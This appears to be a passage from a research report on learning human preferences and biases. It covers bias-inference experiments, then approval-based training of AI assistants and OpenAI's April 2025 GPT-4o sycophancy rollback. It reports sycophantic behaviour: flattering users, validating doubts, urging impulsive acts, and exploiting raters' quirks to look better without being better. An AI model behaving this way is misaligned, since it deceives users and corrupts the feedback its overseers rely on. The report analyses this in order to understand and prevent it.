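A list of biases can be wrong or incomplete. A student might allow two weeks for a paper, underestimate the work and stay up late trying to finish. A machine that can explain lapses only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, where they tried to have a neural network learn the bias instead.

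Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted, so "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" adds the assumption that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That still allows the reversed explanation, in which the person does the worst they can by the opposite reward, so the paper tries two versions of a further assumption. In one, the machine knows the person's true rewards in some tasks and can learn the bias from those tasks. In the other, it knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal, so the neural network that models the person's planning first learns to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusts to the observed behaviour.

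The people were simulated, which meant that Shah and colleagues knew the right answers. Each walked around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were 8,000 demonstrations for each of twelve kinds of walker: an optimal one, five biased ones, and a noisy version of each. In the version with known rewards, the machine knew them for 7,000 of the demonstrations. The score is the reward earned by someone who plans perfectly using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

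| Simulated person | Network assumes optimality | Network assumes noisy rationality | Network learns bias, some rewards known | Network learns bias, no rewards known | Exact planner, assumes near-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive present-biased | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive present-biased, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated present-biased | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
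| Sophisticated present-biased, noisy | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Average of all twelve kinds | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the networks planned imprecisely. For an optimal walker, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues therefore concluded that this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

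The paper's full results favour learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact planner did better when the walkers were nearly consistent, but it did very badly when they were noisy, and its average over all twelve kinds of walker was well below that of either learning method. The noisy, present-biased walkers are most like the people in this report. For them, learning the bias worked very well when the machine had some of the true rewards, but when it had none, learning the bias scored about the same as simply assuming noisy rationality.

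The assumption of near-optimality was also essential. When the network did not start from a perfect planner and learned bias and rewards together, the score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. However, a network trained this way predicted the walkers' moves in new grids better than any other method. A model can therefore predict people's behaviour very well even if it has learned almost nothing about what they want.

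Later work found that bias need not make inference harder. Chan and colleagues, in *Human irrationality* (2021), describe a walker near a hole who could head for either of two rewards. A rational walker moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the choice doesn't reveal which one is. An optimistic walker takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism learns more. According to Skalse and Abate's review, experiments by Chan and colleagues confirmed that wrong models can cause large errors, but less wrong models caused smaller ones, which is more encouraging than the worst case in the theorems.

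Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which people weigh one kind of mistake against another. Someone who throws milk away once there is a 20% chance it has gone bad must regard drinking bad milk as four times as bad as wasting good milk. If every carton were obviously fresh or sour, their choices would not reveal this trade-off. The paper proves that less certain decisions make preferences easier to identify, and that under suitable conditions they reveal the exact trade-off even when the person does not decide optimally.

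### Assistants that learn from approval

AI assistants learn partly from people's ratings, which raises the same problem on a much larger scale. In OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals concern accuracy or safety, and others come from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks.

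A rating can go to an answer that merely feels good. Suppose someone shows an assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer points out the flaw, and a flattering one praises the plan. Let α again be the share of judgements that people make deliberately, and suppose they approve at these rates:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after reflection | 90% | 20% |
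| Approval on impulse | 50% | 90% |
| Overall approval if α = 0.3 | 62% | 69% |
| Overall approval if α = 0.4 | 66% | 62% |

If people reflect on 30% of their ratings, training on approval favours flattery, even though people strongly prefer candour when they reflect. Training favours candour only if α, the share of ratings people reflect on, is above about 0.36. The trainer sees only the overall approval rates, 62% for the candid answer and 69% for the flattering one, which could also come from people who thought carefully and slightly preferred the flattering answer.

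This tendency is known as sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit evaluators' quirks so that its answers look better without being better. Xing's default pull towards longer answers is one such quirk. If that pull is set to zero in Xing's formula, the formula becomes noisy rationality, and any effect the pull has on the actual ratings is counted as quality.

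### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

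Before release, OpenAI tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations of behaviour also generally looked good, though none of those used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who had spent much longer with the model, said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' concerns, and later called this "the wrong call".

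OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns, even when user trials look good.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that a model can please users in a trial even though its makers, on reflection, consider it harmful. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI made several changes at once and does not report results for a version of the update without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also does not give figures for how users rated the same answers at first and after some thought, so we cannot calculate the gap in the table above from this episode.

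### What a thumbs-up measures

The episode could be read as impulse overriding deliberation. Lerman (2026) makes that argument about social media in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. On this account, fast System 1 reactions are more frequent and more predictable than considered judgements, so systems that learn from behaviour mostly learn the reactions. These systems then show people content that prompts more such reactions, which become the next round of training data.

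The argument is plausible but not based on measurement, and extending it from feeds to assistants relies on a further analogy. It also conflicts with Masatlioglu and Vu's model, which might otherwise support it. The model identifies the deliberate component by its consistency, while Lerman describes impulsive reactions as more consistent. If Lerman is right about feeds, applying the model to them could mislabel impulse as deliberate preference and vice versa.

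People might also approve of flattery for reasons other than impulse. The person with the business plan may think hard about the answer and still approve of it because they don't know enough about business to see the flaw. Or people may welcome each compliment on its own and realise only after many of them that the assistant praises everything. OpenAI's remark that it had not fully considered how interactions change over time fits this last explanation at least as well as it fits impulse.

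The explanations call for different remedies. Asking people to pause before they rate would reduce impulsive approval, but it would not help someone who lacks the knowledge to judge. In that case, the rating has to come from an expert, or from the same person after they have seen how the plan turned out. Someone who objects only to the pattern has to rate a month of conversations instead of a single reply.

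An experiment could distinguish haste from later learning. A company could ask a random half of users to reconsider an answer a minute after rating it, before they could learn anything new, and ask the other half a month later. If approval of flattering answers fell after a minute, haste would be the likely cause, unless people took the request itself as a hint. If approval fell only after a month, people had probably learned something about the plan or the assistant.

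Measuring long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI proposes, would catch more of these errors than an immediate thumbs-up. But it relies on much the same assumption as the return-time model, that what lasts is what people value. OpenAI lists emotional over-reliance among the risks of sycophancy, and a person who depends on an assistant's praise may still be returning and giving it high ratings a year later.
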